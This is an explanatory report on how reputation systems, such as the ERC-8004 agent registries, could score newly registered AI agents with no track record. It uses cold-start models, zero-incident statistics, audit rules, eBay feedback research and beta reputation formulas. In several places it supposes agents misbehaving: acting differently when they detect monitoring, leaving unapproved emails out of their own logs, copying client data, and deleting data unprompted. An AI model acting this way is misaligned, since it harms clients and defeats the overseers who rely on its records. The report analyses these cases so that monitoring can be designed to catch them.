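# Starting reputation for newly registered AI agents

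## What a reputation system knows about a new agent

A reputation system collects reports of how participants in a market have behaved and summarises them in a form a stranger can act on, usually a score. Marketplaces for human sellers have relied on such systems since the 1990s, and developers are now building them for AI agents. An AI agent here is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts or trades under its own registered identity. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation that controls it and could answer for what it does. A registry issues the identities and may also store feedback or scores.

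A reputation system relies on past behaviour, but a newcomer is a registered agent with no recorded history in the system that is scoring it. Buyers still have to decide how to treat it. The newcomer's starting score is the value that the system assigns or implies for it. Even if the system leaves the score blank, a buyer who sorts by score has to place the newcomer somewhere.

Three hypothetical agents have profiles that show zero incidents (harmful or rule-breaking acts). Agent A registered this morning and has done no jobs. Agent B has done 1,000 monitored jobs, so if it had misbehaved in any of them, someone might have noticed and recorded it. Agent C has also done 1,000 jobs, but nobody monitored any of them.

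B's zero is evidence of good conduct, though how strong depends on how well its jobs were monitored. A's zero is not evidence of anything, and neither is C's, since C's profile would look the same if it had cheated on every job. Unlike A, C has had a thousand clients who chose it or were at least routed to it, which may be evidence of its price or speed but not of whether it caused incidents. A profile that shows "0 incidents" for all three hides these differences. Showing "1,000 jobs, 0 incidents" may be worse, because C then looks as well proven as B.

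### From registration to the first job

ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It defines an Identity Registry, a Reputation Registry and a Validation Registry. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and its contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 registered agents across Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base by 13 May 2026, though most were placeholders rather than working services.

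To register an agent, someone only has to send a transaction to the Identity Registry, which issues a token with the next free number. That number identifies the agent on that chain from then on. The token can point to a registration file, stored elsewhere, in which the owner gives the agent's name, what it does, the addresses where other software can reach it and the kinds of trust evidence it supports. According to a draft of the standard hosted by Ethereum, cryptography can tie the file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The file may also list the agent's identities on other chains, but nobody verifies those links, so an agent with a long history on one chain can be a newcomer on another.

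The Reputation Registry holds feedback entries that clients submit, each with a number and up to two free-form labels for what the number measures. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples such as a quality rating out of 100, uptime, response time and cumulative revenue. The contract stores the number, the labels and a flag for withdrawn feedback. A link to a longer report, which may include proof of payment, goes only into the event log, which outside services can read but other contracts cannot.

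The registry does not store an overall score for the agent. It offers a function that averages entries, and the caller has to choose which reviewers and which labels to include. The result, as Xiong and colleagues explain, is a plain mean. If $n$ entries about the agent pass both filters and their authors have not since withdrawn them, and the numbers in them are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}$$

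A new agent has no entries, so $n$ is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Any software that uses the average then needs a rule for interpreting the missing value.

This minimalism was deliberate. A reply in the forum thread *ERC-8004*, about an early draft, gave the main reason for keeping ratings off the blockchain: nobody would base trust on a single entry, and people would always combine and weight entries, which is hard to do in a contract. Scoring is therefore left to whoever builds on the registry, and their methods differ enough that the same entries can give an agent a respectable score in one place and a poor one in another. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the documentation for one explorer of these registries, describes a score that counts only numbers between 0 and 100 under labels from the explorer's own list, with a penalty for feedback from wallets (blockchain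 accounts) that have little history. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed scoring layer, halves the score of an agent with one piece of feedback and removes the reduction only at 1,024 pieces.

The rules on who may submit feedback have changed since the first drafts, so older descriptions of the standard are misleading. In the August 2025 text, an agent that accepted a task authorised its client to leave feedback afterwards. A later draft was stricter, and the contract would reject any feedback without the agent's signed permission. That gave agents some protection against strangers, but it also let an agent block feedback from an unhappy client by withholding its signature. The deployed version dropped the requirement. The feedback function in Quicknode's (2026) code sample has no authorisation field, and Xiong and colleagues confirm that a reviewer needs no stake, registration or earlier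 dealings with the agent. The contract rejects feedback only from the agent's owner and its approved operators. A new agent's first feedback may therefore come from a real client, a rival, or its own principal using another wallet.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might re-run the job with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation that the computation ran as claimed. This could help a newcomer more than any other part of the design, because a validator can check an agent's first job as easily as a later one. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry on the main networks up to mid-May 2026.

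Other parties use the resulting score to decide how to deal with the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the purpose of such registries as helping a counterparty decide whether to recognise, trust or challenge an agent. A buyer, who may be another agent, uses the score to select a provider from a list. A gateway, the software between an agent and the tools or data it wants to use, uses it to set permissions. A payment system may use it to limit how much money the agent can receive at once. A wrong score does the most direct damage when it sets a payment limit. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, point out that agents increasingly pick and pay providers with no human reviewing the counterparty, and that if the permitted payment grows with the provider's score, anyone who can inflate the score can also raise the sum at risk without limit.

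None of these mechanisms reliably distinguishes A, B and C. The Reputation Registry records feedback rather than jobs, so a job that gets no feedback leaves no trace there. If C's clients left none, C's entry is as empty as A's. B's may be empty too, because a monitor that finds nothing wrong has no particular reason to pay for a transaction to report it. Labels are free-form, so someone could create one for "monitored, no incident", but the standard does not call for it. The routine checks that SATI recommends cover whether an agent is reachable, how fast it is and how often it succeeds, so an agent could do well on all of them while copying its clients' data.

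Most entries are also empty. Based on counts from Xiong and colleagues, about 80% of registered agents had never received any feedback, and the share was about 95% on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain.

### The cold-start deadlock

Buyers prefer agents with a record, but an agent needs jobs to build one. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. In its pure form, where buyers hire only agents with a record, a new agent can never get its first job.

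Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, give a compact version of it. They describe an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1: the score $F$, which measures how well others have rated the agent, and the maturity $M$, which measures how much evidence stands behind the rating. Maturity evolves as

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\rho)M_t + \rho\,\sigma(F_t, M_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of new observable interaction that the current reputation attracts and $\rho$ is the weight on recent activity. They assume that $\sigma(F,0)=0$, and likewise that the volume of business $v(F,0)$ is zero. Put $M_0 = 0$ into the equation and $M$ stays at zero for ever. The value of $F$ makes no difference. A system could hand every newcomer a perfect score and in this model they would still get no work, because buyers ignore a score with nothing behind it.

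Gatta and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this deadlock rather than demonstrate it. They avoid it by starting new identities at a small positive maturity, and they note that some baseline demand for untested agents would also remove it. Real markets usually have such demand, from buyers who are curious, in a hurry, or looking for the lowest price. How severe the deadlock is for AI agents is an empirical question, and a lack of feedback is not enough evidence to answer it, because many agents without feedback never ran a service.

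Agent C fits the model badly. Gatta and colleagues assume that better work always produces better feedback, which is reasonable for B but false for C, whose clients could not tell better work from worse. After a thousand jobs, the system still has too little evidence about C's conduct, so C's cold start continues in that respect and could last for another thousand jobs.

### How agents differ from human sellers

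A new human seller on a marketplace has the cold-start problem too, but the platform usually has some information about the person. According to Gatta and colleagues, centralised platforms can require a verified payment method or business credentials, keep the transaction history, suspend the account, and in some cases rely on a contract or an identity check. A seller who cheats may therefore lose more than a rating. An open agent registry requires none of this. It provides what Gatta and colleagues call protocol identity (a stable number on a ledger) without economic identity (a link from that number to someone who can bear the consequences).

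Identities also cost almost nothing to make. Xiong and colleagues found a single Ethereum transaction that registered 182 agents, and transactions that register more than one agent account for 48% of all agents on that chain. Bulk registration does not prove bad intent, because some of the largest registrants are platforms that create identities and pass them to their users. One account on Base had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. Agents are also easy to copy. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 distinct texts among the 98,702 agents with a usable description. Identical descriptions do not prove identical software, but a principal with one working agent can run a hundred copies of it.

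Identities that are easy to create allow two kinds of abuse. Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning as a newcomer. The whitewasher's new profile looks exactly like Agent A's, so some agents in A's position have a bad history. Sybil identities are many identities that one principal secretly runs at the same time. They can pose as satisfied clients of one another or spread the principal's misconduct over so many names that no single record looks alarming. Human sellers do both too, but each account takes them more effort.

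The last difference, which has no close human parallel, is that an agent can keep its record while the system behind it changes. A person who has traded honestly for years brings more or less the same character to the next sale, but an agent's identity is a number attached to whatever software its owner currently runs. The owner can replace the language model overnight, or rewrite its instructions, without losing the feedback. In ERC-8004 the identity is also a transferable token, so an owner can sell it along with its record. (The contract clears the old payout address on transfer, but the feedback stays with the agent's number.) B's thousand clean jobs are evidence about the system that did them. A buyer who hires B today is assuming that it is still the same system, and nothing in the registry guarantees this.

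How much these differences matter depends more on the registry than on the seller being software. If a company runs a closed marketplace, checks who its developers are and logs every model change, its new agents are much like newcomers on any other platform.

### Two ways to be wrong about a newcomer

A system can trust a newcomer that turns out to be bad, or it can shut out one that would have been good. With the same information, any rule that makes one of these errors rarer will make the other more common.

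Where to draw the line depends on the stakes. Suppose a buyer gains $g$ if the agent does the job honestly and loses $L$ if it does not, and believes that the newcomer is honest with probability $p$. Hiring is worthwhile on average when $pg > (1-p)L$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{L+g}$$

If the buyer stands to gain or lose 10 dollars, a newcomer only needs to be more likely honest than not. If the job also gives the agent access to an account, raising the possible loss to 990 dollars, the buyer needs to be more than 99% sure that the agent is honest. De Rossi and colleagues similarly wrote that security should be proportional to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. A single starting score works for every purpose only if the buyer or gateway adjusts the threshold to the job.

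For Agents A and C, $p$ can only come from outside the agent's own record, for instance from the base rate, which is the share of comparable agents that behave well. A buyer who mistakes C's thousand jobs for B's will set $p$ too high and make the first kind of error. A buyer who treats A's blank profile as a bad sign may make the second kind, although some suspicion is justified because whitewashers also have blank profiles.

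The two errors also harm different people, and only one of these harms is easy to see. When a bad newcomer gets through, the victim may complain, and the complaint may enter the record. Shutting out a good newcomer harms its principal and the buyers it would have served better or more cheaply, most of whom will never learn of the loss. An operator who tunes a system by counting complaints will therefore tend to make it stricter, whether or not the market needs that. Individual buyers also tend to be strict with newcomers, because the first to hire an untested agent takes the whole risk, while later buyers can read the resulting feedback for free.

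## What zero recorded incidents can and cannot show

An agent may have a clean record because it has never worked (Agent A), because it worked where nobody was monitoring (Agent C), because the monitoring missed what it did, or because it behaved well. Only good behaviour is a reason to trust it. Agent B has a clean record over a thousand monitored jobs, but it is unclear how much bad behaviour the monitoring would have caught.

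Detection here means that someone noticed an incident and recorded it. If an agent overcharges a client who notices but doesn't report the overcharge, the record is the same as if the client had never noticed.

Some incidents reach the record late. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. A list of that agent's incidents compiled in July would have omitted this one even if OpenAI had reported everything it knew. Delay is a bigger problem for new agents because all of their jobs are recent, while an established agent has some jobs old enough for most problems to have surfaced.

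### The chance of a clean record

The incident rate $p$ is the chance that the agent causes an incident in a given job. Coverage $c$ is the share of its jobs that someone monitors, and the detection probability $d$ is the chance that an incident in a monitored job gets into the record. A job adds an incident to the record only if the agent causes one, someone is monitoring that job, and the monitoring works. The chance of all this is $p \times d \times c$. If the jobs are independent of one another, the chance that $n$ of them leave the record clean is

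$$P(\text{clean record}) = (1 - p\,d\,c)^n$$

Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 5% of its jobs, and monitoring catches 30% of the incidents in the jobs it covers. If every job is monitored, the agent has a 4.9% chance of a clean record after 200 jobs and less than one chance in three million after 1,000. If one job in ten is monitored, the chances are 74% and 22%. If no jobs are monitored, the agent is certain to have a clean record however many it does, as is a new agent that has not yet done any.

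Because $p$, $d$ and $c$ appear only as a product, a clean record cannot show their individual values. The agent above, with one job in ten monitored, has a product of 0.0015. So does an agent that breaks the rules in only 0.15% of jobs, if monitoring covers every job and catches every violation. Their records are equally likely to be clean, although the first agent misbehaves 33 times as often. A buyer needs to know something about the monitoring to tell them apart.

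The formula also assumes that agents behave no better in monitored jobs than in the others, which may not hold. An agent that can tell when it is being monitored can misbehave only in the other jobs and keep a clean record even if coverage is 90%. The relevant figure is the share of incidents that occur in monitored jobs, which equals the share of jobs monitored only if the monitor picks jobs at random and does not announce its choice. Coverage also depends on the kind of incident. Routine uptime checks cover outages but not the theft of client data.

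To account for delays in recording incidents, let $F(a)$ be the share of eventually detected incidents that enter the record within $a$ days. The detection probability for a monitored job that ended $a$ days ago is then $d \times F(a)$ instead of $d$. If incidents typically take two months to enter the record, a newcomer that did 300 jobs in its first month has hardly more evidence behind it than one that did none.

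### How high the incident rate could still be

Suppose nobody knows $p$. A buyer can still ask how high it could be before a clean record becomes surprising, and by the usual convention a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance. Set the formula equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, and the result is $n \ln(1 - pdc) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-x)$ is close to $-x$ when $x$ is small, the highest incident rate that the clean record fails to rule out is

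$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,d\,c}$$

When $d$ and $c$ are both 1, this is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They give the simple form, $3/n$, for more than 30 patients.

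If detection is perfect, 300 monitored jobs without an incident put an upper bound of about 1% on the incident rate. The bound rises to 3.3% if monitoring catches only 30% of incidents, and to 33% if it also covers only one job in ten. For A, $n$ is zero, so the chance of a clean record is 100% whatever the value of $p$, and the record rules out no value of $p$. The same is true for C, because $c$ is zero.

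A short record with no incidents is weaker evidence than people tend to expect. If monitoring detects a violation 30% of the time, an agent that breaks the rules in every job has a 5.8% chance of completing eight monitored jobs with nothing recorded. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, so eight clean jobs do not rule out even an agent that always breaks the rules.

The practical way to find a value for $d$ is to plant incidents and count how many the monitoring catches. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own surrounding software kept about itself. A hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before so that later edits can be detected, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. By the same rule used for zero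 incidents, zero misses in 28 attempts means the outside log could still be missing about one case in ten. The experiment also provides little evidence about subtler misconduct, such as an agent that does the job it was hired for but gives slightly biased advice.

The bound is the highest incident rate still compatible with the record, which can be far above a sensible estimate of the agent's actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds to be conservative may backfire when the number goes into a later prediction or decision. Suppose a gateway treats the bound as the agent's incident rate. It would assign a rate of 10% to an agent with 30 clean and perfectly monitored jobs, and would choose an established agent with a known rate of 5% instead. In a market where hardly any agent has a rate above 1%, the new agent would probably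 have been the better choice.

The paper recommends an informative prior instead, a starting belief based on everything known before the record comes in. Priors designed to express ignorance are a poor substitute because they give different estimates from the same record. After ten clean jobs with perfect detection, the uniform prior gives an expected incident rate of 8.3%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 4.5%.

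### How likely the agent is to be bad

A simple informative prior uses the base rate. Suppose that 10% of the agents in a market are bad and break the rules in 5% of their jobs, that the rest never do, and that monitoring catches 30% of incidents. Write $q$ for the chance that a bad agent would have a record as clean as the one in front of the buyer. A good agent always has a clean record, so Bayes' theorem gives

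$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{clean record}) = \frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q + 0.9}, \qquad q = (1 - 0.05 \times 0.3 \times c)^n$$

| Record with no incidents | Chance that a bad agent would have it ($q$) | Probability that this agent is bad |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs (Agent A) | 100% | 10% |
| 200 jobs, one in ten monitored | 74% | 7.6% |
| 200 jobs, all monitored | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 jobs, none monitored (Agent C) | 100% | 10% |
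| 1,000 jobs, one in ten monitored | 22% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 jobs, all monitored (Agent B) | 0.00003% | 0.000003% |

A and C both stay at 10%, the same as if the buyer had never looked at their records. Light monitoring helps little, since monitoring one in ten of 200 jobs lowers the figure by less than 2.5 percentage points.

B's result, three in a hundred million, is too low to believe. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on bad agents breaking the rules in exactly 5% of jobs. If they do so in 0.5% of jobs, or if monitoring catches 3% of incidents instead of 30%, the probability for B is 2.4%. The model also leaves out some ways an agent can be bad. B's principal may have replaced the underlying software last week, or B may have behaved well for a thousand small jobs while waiting for a large one. Once a record is this long, such doubts outweigh any evidence that more clean jobs could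 add.

The table gives the chance that the *agent* is bad. The chance of an incident in its next job is lower, since bad agents in this example misbehave in only 5% of jobs. For A, it is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. The buyer with 990 dollars at risk, who has to be 99% sure of an honest job, could therefore hire A if bad agents misbehave at random. If bad agents can recognise a 990-dollar opportunity, they will misbehave on that job, and the buyer's chance of an incident with A rises to 10%.

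These conclusions all depend on the 10% figure, which an agent's own record can't provide. The figure should also be the base rate among newcomers, which may be worse than the rate among all agents because some newcomers are whitewashers.

### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

A buyer wants to predict what an agent will do, while an auditor usually has to decide whether a specific statement about the past is true. Zhao gives a rule for making that decision, with three possible verdicts.

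Before applying the rule, the auditor must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and how those records will determine the verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. An auditor can work with "every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with policy P-7". In Zhao's example, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand, through an authorization server that the agent does not control.

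The claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every such action and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. If the violation is an omission, such as a failure to get approval, the auditor may infer it only from a record that is complete for the relevant period.

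Zhao illustrates the rule with a constructed case of a firm whose agent emails documents:

- For one email, the agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway all agree, and the server shows an approval given in time. This email complied, but the claim about March also needs every other email to check out.
- For another, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation and the gateway recorded the delivery, while the server's complete log contains no approval. A confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count under P-7, so this one email contradicts the whole claim.
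- A storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour of a third email. The missing approval may be missing only from the record, so this one is undecidable.
- The gateway shows a fourth email that the agent's log does not contain. The log carries valid signatures, but people may have used the same account, and nobody can tell whether the agent sent it. This is undecidable too.

An auditor can call a claim supported only if some evidence rules out an unrecorded violation, which Zhao calls the coverage condition. Suppose an agent claims that it sent only approved emails, and it writes its own log and can leave things out. In one case it sent two approved emails and logged both. In another it also sent an unapproved third email and did not log it. The logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both cases. That verdict can't be "supported", which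 would be wrong in the second case, or "contradicted", which would be wrong in the first. Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects existing entries but cannot reveal a missing one. The auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, such as one from a gateway that every email must pass through.

One properly documented violation is enough to contradict a claim of good conduct, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action, including those nobody has reason to suspect.

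The rule gives results that look odd at first when applied to the claim that an agent caused no incident in any of its jobs. For C the claim is undecidable, as expected. It is also undecidable for B if the monitoring catches only 30% of incidents, because B could have caused one that was never recorded. If the registry can show that A has done no jobs, the claim about A is, taken literally, supported, because A had no jobs in which to cause an incident. The agent with no history therefore gets the best verdict, and B does no better than C even though B has the strongest evidence.

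Zhao's rule is working correctly here, because it tests claims about past conduct and A's past conduct is spotless. A reputation system that ranked agents by these verdicts would be using them to predict future conduct, which the rule does not test. The Bayesian calculation gives B credit for a thousand partly reliable observations but does not certify B. A profile could usefully show both the verdict and the Bayesian result.

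### Lists of incidents without a count of jobs

A buyer who finds no incidents in an agent's own record might look for the agent in a public list of failures. The most detailed list so far is *The Agent Incident Registry*, by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), which does not issue identities and so is not a registry in the sense used elsewhere in this report. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 entries on events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each entry has a source, a supporting quotation and labels for what happened.

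Kumar and colleagues tell readers not to use such a list to calculate risk scores or failure rates, or to rank vendors. Nobody knows how many jobs the agents did, so the number of incidents can't be converted into a rate. Suppose one vendor has five entries from ten million jobs and another has one entry from a hundred thousand. The first vendor's incident rate is a twentieth of the second's, even though it has more entries. The incident counts are also unreliable, because vendors with good disclosure programmes show up more often than vendors that keep quiet, and because a campaign with thousands of victims gets a single entry, just like a minor mishap.

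The share of recorded events that caused harm varies greatly with how the events became public. A real party was harmed in 179 of the 202 entries that came to light as attacks in the wild or as failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 that began as a researcher's disclosure or demonstration. The overall share of harmful events, 38%, so mostly reflects the mix of these two groups. Among entries in which a generative AI agent acted, the share is 24%, but it rises to 40% without the ten websites that contributed most.

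Harm occurred in 8% of the entries about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. The gap may reflect a real danger of autonomy, but this list is not enough to establish that, because the entries about assistants come mainly from researchers who were looking for weaknesses, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents are attacks or failures in actual use. If a scoring system used these figures to lower every autonomous agent's starting score, the lower scores would at least partly reflect how incidents are reported.

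An agent that does not appear in the list is in C's position. It may have done many jobs or none, and a buyer can't tell who, if anyone, was monitoring it. Its absence from the list should therefore not change the buyer's estimate.

The list is more useful for deciding what a monitor should look for. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as an agent deleting data on its own initiative, and 87 of them did real harm. InjecAgent, a widely used test suite with 1,054 cases, covers only situations in which an attacker has planted instructions, so an agent could pass every case without giving any evidence about failures that involve no attacker.

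### When missing feedback is a bad sign

In the cases so far, a record with no incidents has been neutral or mildly reassuring. It can also be a bad sign, if the clients who don't report are the unhappy ones.

The best evidence comes from eBay, where buyers and sellers could choose whether to rate each other. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (2006; journal version 2008), Dellarocas and Wood studied 51,062 completed auctions of rare coins from April to September 2002. Buyers left a rating in 68% of them, and 99% of those ratings were positive. If the buyers who left no rating had the same experiences as those who did, about 99% of all buyers were happy.

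The raw counts suggest that they did not. Sellers gave a negative rating in 1.0% of the auctions in which the buyer left no rating and in 0.2% of those in which the buyer left one. Most of these complaints were about buyers who never paid, so their silence is unsurprising, but the difference does confirm that buyers are more often silent when an auction goes wrong.

Dellarocas and Wood used such patterns to estimate what they could not observe. Their basic model has three outcomes for each trader (good, mildly disappointing and bad) and assumes that traders either report the outcome truthfully or say nothing. The model gives a formula for the probability of each combination of ratings. For example, the chance that both sides leave a positive rating is the chance that both are satisfied, multiplied by the chance that a satisfied buyer reports it and the chance that a satisfied seller does.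 If silence counts as a fourth kind of rating, there are 16 combinations and 15 unknowns, and they looked for the values that best fit the observed counts. A more elaborate model adds the timing of the ratings and lets each trader react to the other's rating.

In the elaborate model, an estimated 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. Mildly dissatisfied buyers account for almost all of the gap between 99% and 79%. When the seller had not yet left a rating, satisfied buyers left one 68% of the time and mildly dissatisfied buyers only 2.6% of the time. Very dissatisfied buyers left a rating about 79% of the time, but this estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 52% to 97%, and the basic model gave 41%).

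These reporting rates can be used as values of $d$. For mild disappointments on eBay, $d$ was around 0.026, so by the rule of three, a seller with 300 sales and no neutral ratings could still have disappointed buyers in up to 38% of them. For serious failures, the same 300 sales give a bound of about 1.3%. A clean record on eBay was therefore decent evidence against outright fraud but almost no evidence against shoddy work.

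A missing rating is also informative. In the basic model, a buyer picked at random was satisfied 81.5% of the time, but a calculation from the same estimates gives only about 45% for a buyer who left no rating. Dellarocas and Wood concluded that eBay should show on each trader's profile the number of transactions without feedback, which it did not do at the time.

They also found that bad ratings tended to arrive later than good ones, so delay is a problem here too. Some buyers seem to have stayed silent out of fear or courtesy. After a seller gave them a positive rating, mildly dissatisfied buyers were about a third as likely to post a neutral rating at any given moment. Very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain, perhaps because a seller who had already given their one rating could no longer retaliate.

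The model does not account for traders who lie, so it would give wrong results in a market full of forged reviews. A buyer's dissatisfaction also does not prove that the seller was bad. According to the paper, some buyers had misunderstood how eBay worked.

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, turned the idea into a score by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions instead of only the rated ones. If two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one made 120 sales and the other made 200, the usual percentage is 99% for both, while the new score is 82.5% for the first and 49.5% for the second. In a field experiment, eBay gave sellers with high scores more prominence in its search results, and buyers who saw those results were more likely to buy again. This is stronger evidence than a statistical model,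 because eBay used buyers' silence to help identify sellers who then kept their customers happier.

Biased feedback is still useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model of how buyers learn to eBay's internal data and a survey. They found that after 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type is above 95%, despite the bias in ratings. But eBay buyers can usually see whether an item arrived and matches its photograph. A client whose agent secretly copied its data would not know to report it, and correcting for reporting bias cannot reveal the copying.

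### How much weight to give silence

Silence should lower the estimate of an agent only if the clients of bad agents are silent more often than the clients of good ones. Suppose again that 10% of agents are bad, and that 70% of a good agent's clients leave feedback but only 50% of a bad agent's do. One completed job without feedback then raises the probability that the agent is bad from 10% to 15.6%. If only 5% of a good agent's clients and 4% of a bad agent's leave feedback, one such job raises it to 10.1%, a change too small to act on. Current agent registries are probably closer to the second case, since most of their agents have never received any feedback.

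The buyer also has to know that there was a job. A has no feedback because it has no clients, so lowering its estimate would be a mistake. Since ERC-8004 does not count jobs, a buyer who relies on it alone should leave the estimate unchanged for both A and C. Payment records might supply that count. Even then, C's lack of feedback would be evidence only about qualities its clients could judge, such as speed or price.

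Silence from a monitor is different, because a monitor typically reports only problems. If it was running and could have caught an incident, its silence should raise the buyer's opinion of the agent, as it does for B. A monitor that was switched off also reports nothing, so the record has to show that it was running.

Gaps in the monitoring require the same comparison between good and bad agents. In Zhao's example, a storage migration destroyed the log, so the claim is undecidable and the auditor may not treat the gap as a violation. A buyer may still draw conclusions from the gap, but not if the migration affected all agents' logs equally. Suppose instead that principals can interrupt the monitoring themselves, and do so in 2% of jobs for good agents and 10% for bad ones. A single gap then raises the probability that the agent is bad from 10% to 36%.

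## Computing a starting score without a track record

The Bayesian calculation for Agents A, B and C divided agents into good ones that never cause an incident and bad ones that cause incidents at a known rate. Real agents' failure rates vary widely, and an established agent usually has a few failures on its record. A scoring formula has to handle records that mix successes and failures, and still give a sensible score when the record is empty. A well-known formula from e-commerce research of the early 2000s does both.

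### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from an unknown success rate, the chance that any given job with the agent goes well. Before the first job, their model treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each good outcome then makes high rates more likely, and each bad outcome makes low rates more likely. After $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes, the probabilities follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. The score is the average of that distribution:

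$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A newcomer scores 1/2. One good job raises the score to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. If the third job goes badly, the score drops to 3/5. Seven good outcomes and one bad give 0.8, a little below the raw success rate of 87.5%. The formula works as if every agent began with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one, so unlike the plain average in ERC-8004, it never divides by zero.

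For display, Jøsang and Ismail rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, which puts a newcomer at 0. An agent with ten good and ten bad jobs also scores 0, although a buyer knows far more about it.

The counts need not be whole numbers. A half-satisfied client can add 0.5 to each, and an operator can give large transactions more weight than small ones. Fractions can also account for imperfect monitoring. If monitoring catches 30% of incidents, a monitored job with no recorded incident should add about 0.3 to $r$, while a recorded incident should add a full 1 to $s$. (With a success rate of $\theta$, the chance that a monitored job has no recorded incident is $1-0.3(1-\theta)$. When $\theta$ is near 1, this is close to $\theta^{0.3}$, the factor that 0.3 of a good outcome contributes to the beta calculation.) Agent B's thousand monitored jobs then count as 300 good outcomes, for a score of 0.997.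 Agent C's thousand unmonitored jobs add nothing, so C stays at 0.5, the same as A. Software that counts every job without a recorded incident as a success would give both B and C a score of 0.999.

Jøsang and Ismail also discount feedback from reviewers who have little reputation. Praise from a reviewer with five good outcomes and no bad ones adds 0.625 to $r$ instead of 1, and praise from a reviewer with no record adds nothing. This is a sensible defence against Sybil identities, but it creates a second cold-start problem. If a new agent's first clients are also new agents, their praise doesn't change its score. In a market that opens with only newcomers, no feedback would count unless the operator trusted some reviewers from the beginning.

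### Putting a base rate into the formula

Starting everyone at 0.5 makes sense only if about half of newcomers' jobs go well. Subjective logic, a method that Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence, lets the operator choose a different starting point:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r + W a}{r + s + W}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{W}{r + s + W}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the amounts of good and bad evidence, as before. The base rate $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of jobs that go well for comparable agents. The prior weight $W$ sets how many outcomes the base rate counts as. With $W=2$ and $a=0.5$, this is the 2002 formula.

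The uncertainty is the fraction of the score's weight that rests on the base rate instead of the agent's own record. The rest is split between belief that the agent will do well, $r/(r+s+W)$, and disbelief, $s/(r+s+W)$. The three always add up to 1, and the score equals belief plus $a$ times uncertainty. For a newcomer, belief and disbelief are both 0, so uncertainty is 1. Reporting the uncertainty next to the score is one way to show how much evidence the score is based on, which the score alone doesn't indicate.

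### Two agents that both score 0.90

With $W=2$ and $a=0.9$, a newcomer scores $1.8/2 = 0.90$. An agent with 18 good and 2 bad jobs also scores $(18+1.8)/22 = 0.90$. But the newcomer's uncertainty is 1, while the veteran's is $2/22$, or about 0.09.

The whole distribution of possible success rates shows how different the two cases are. It is again a beta distribution, with parameters $r+Wa$ and $s+W(1-a)$. In this table, each agent's success rate has a 5% chance of being below the lower bound and a 5% chance of being above the upper bound. The third agent is busy but mediocre.

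| Agent | Score (mean) | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

If a marketplace sorts by the mean, the newcomer and the veteran tie for first place. If it sorts by the lower bound, the newcomer comes last, behind an agent that fails one job in five. If it sorts by the upper bound, the newcomer comes first.

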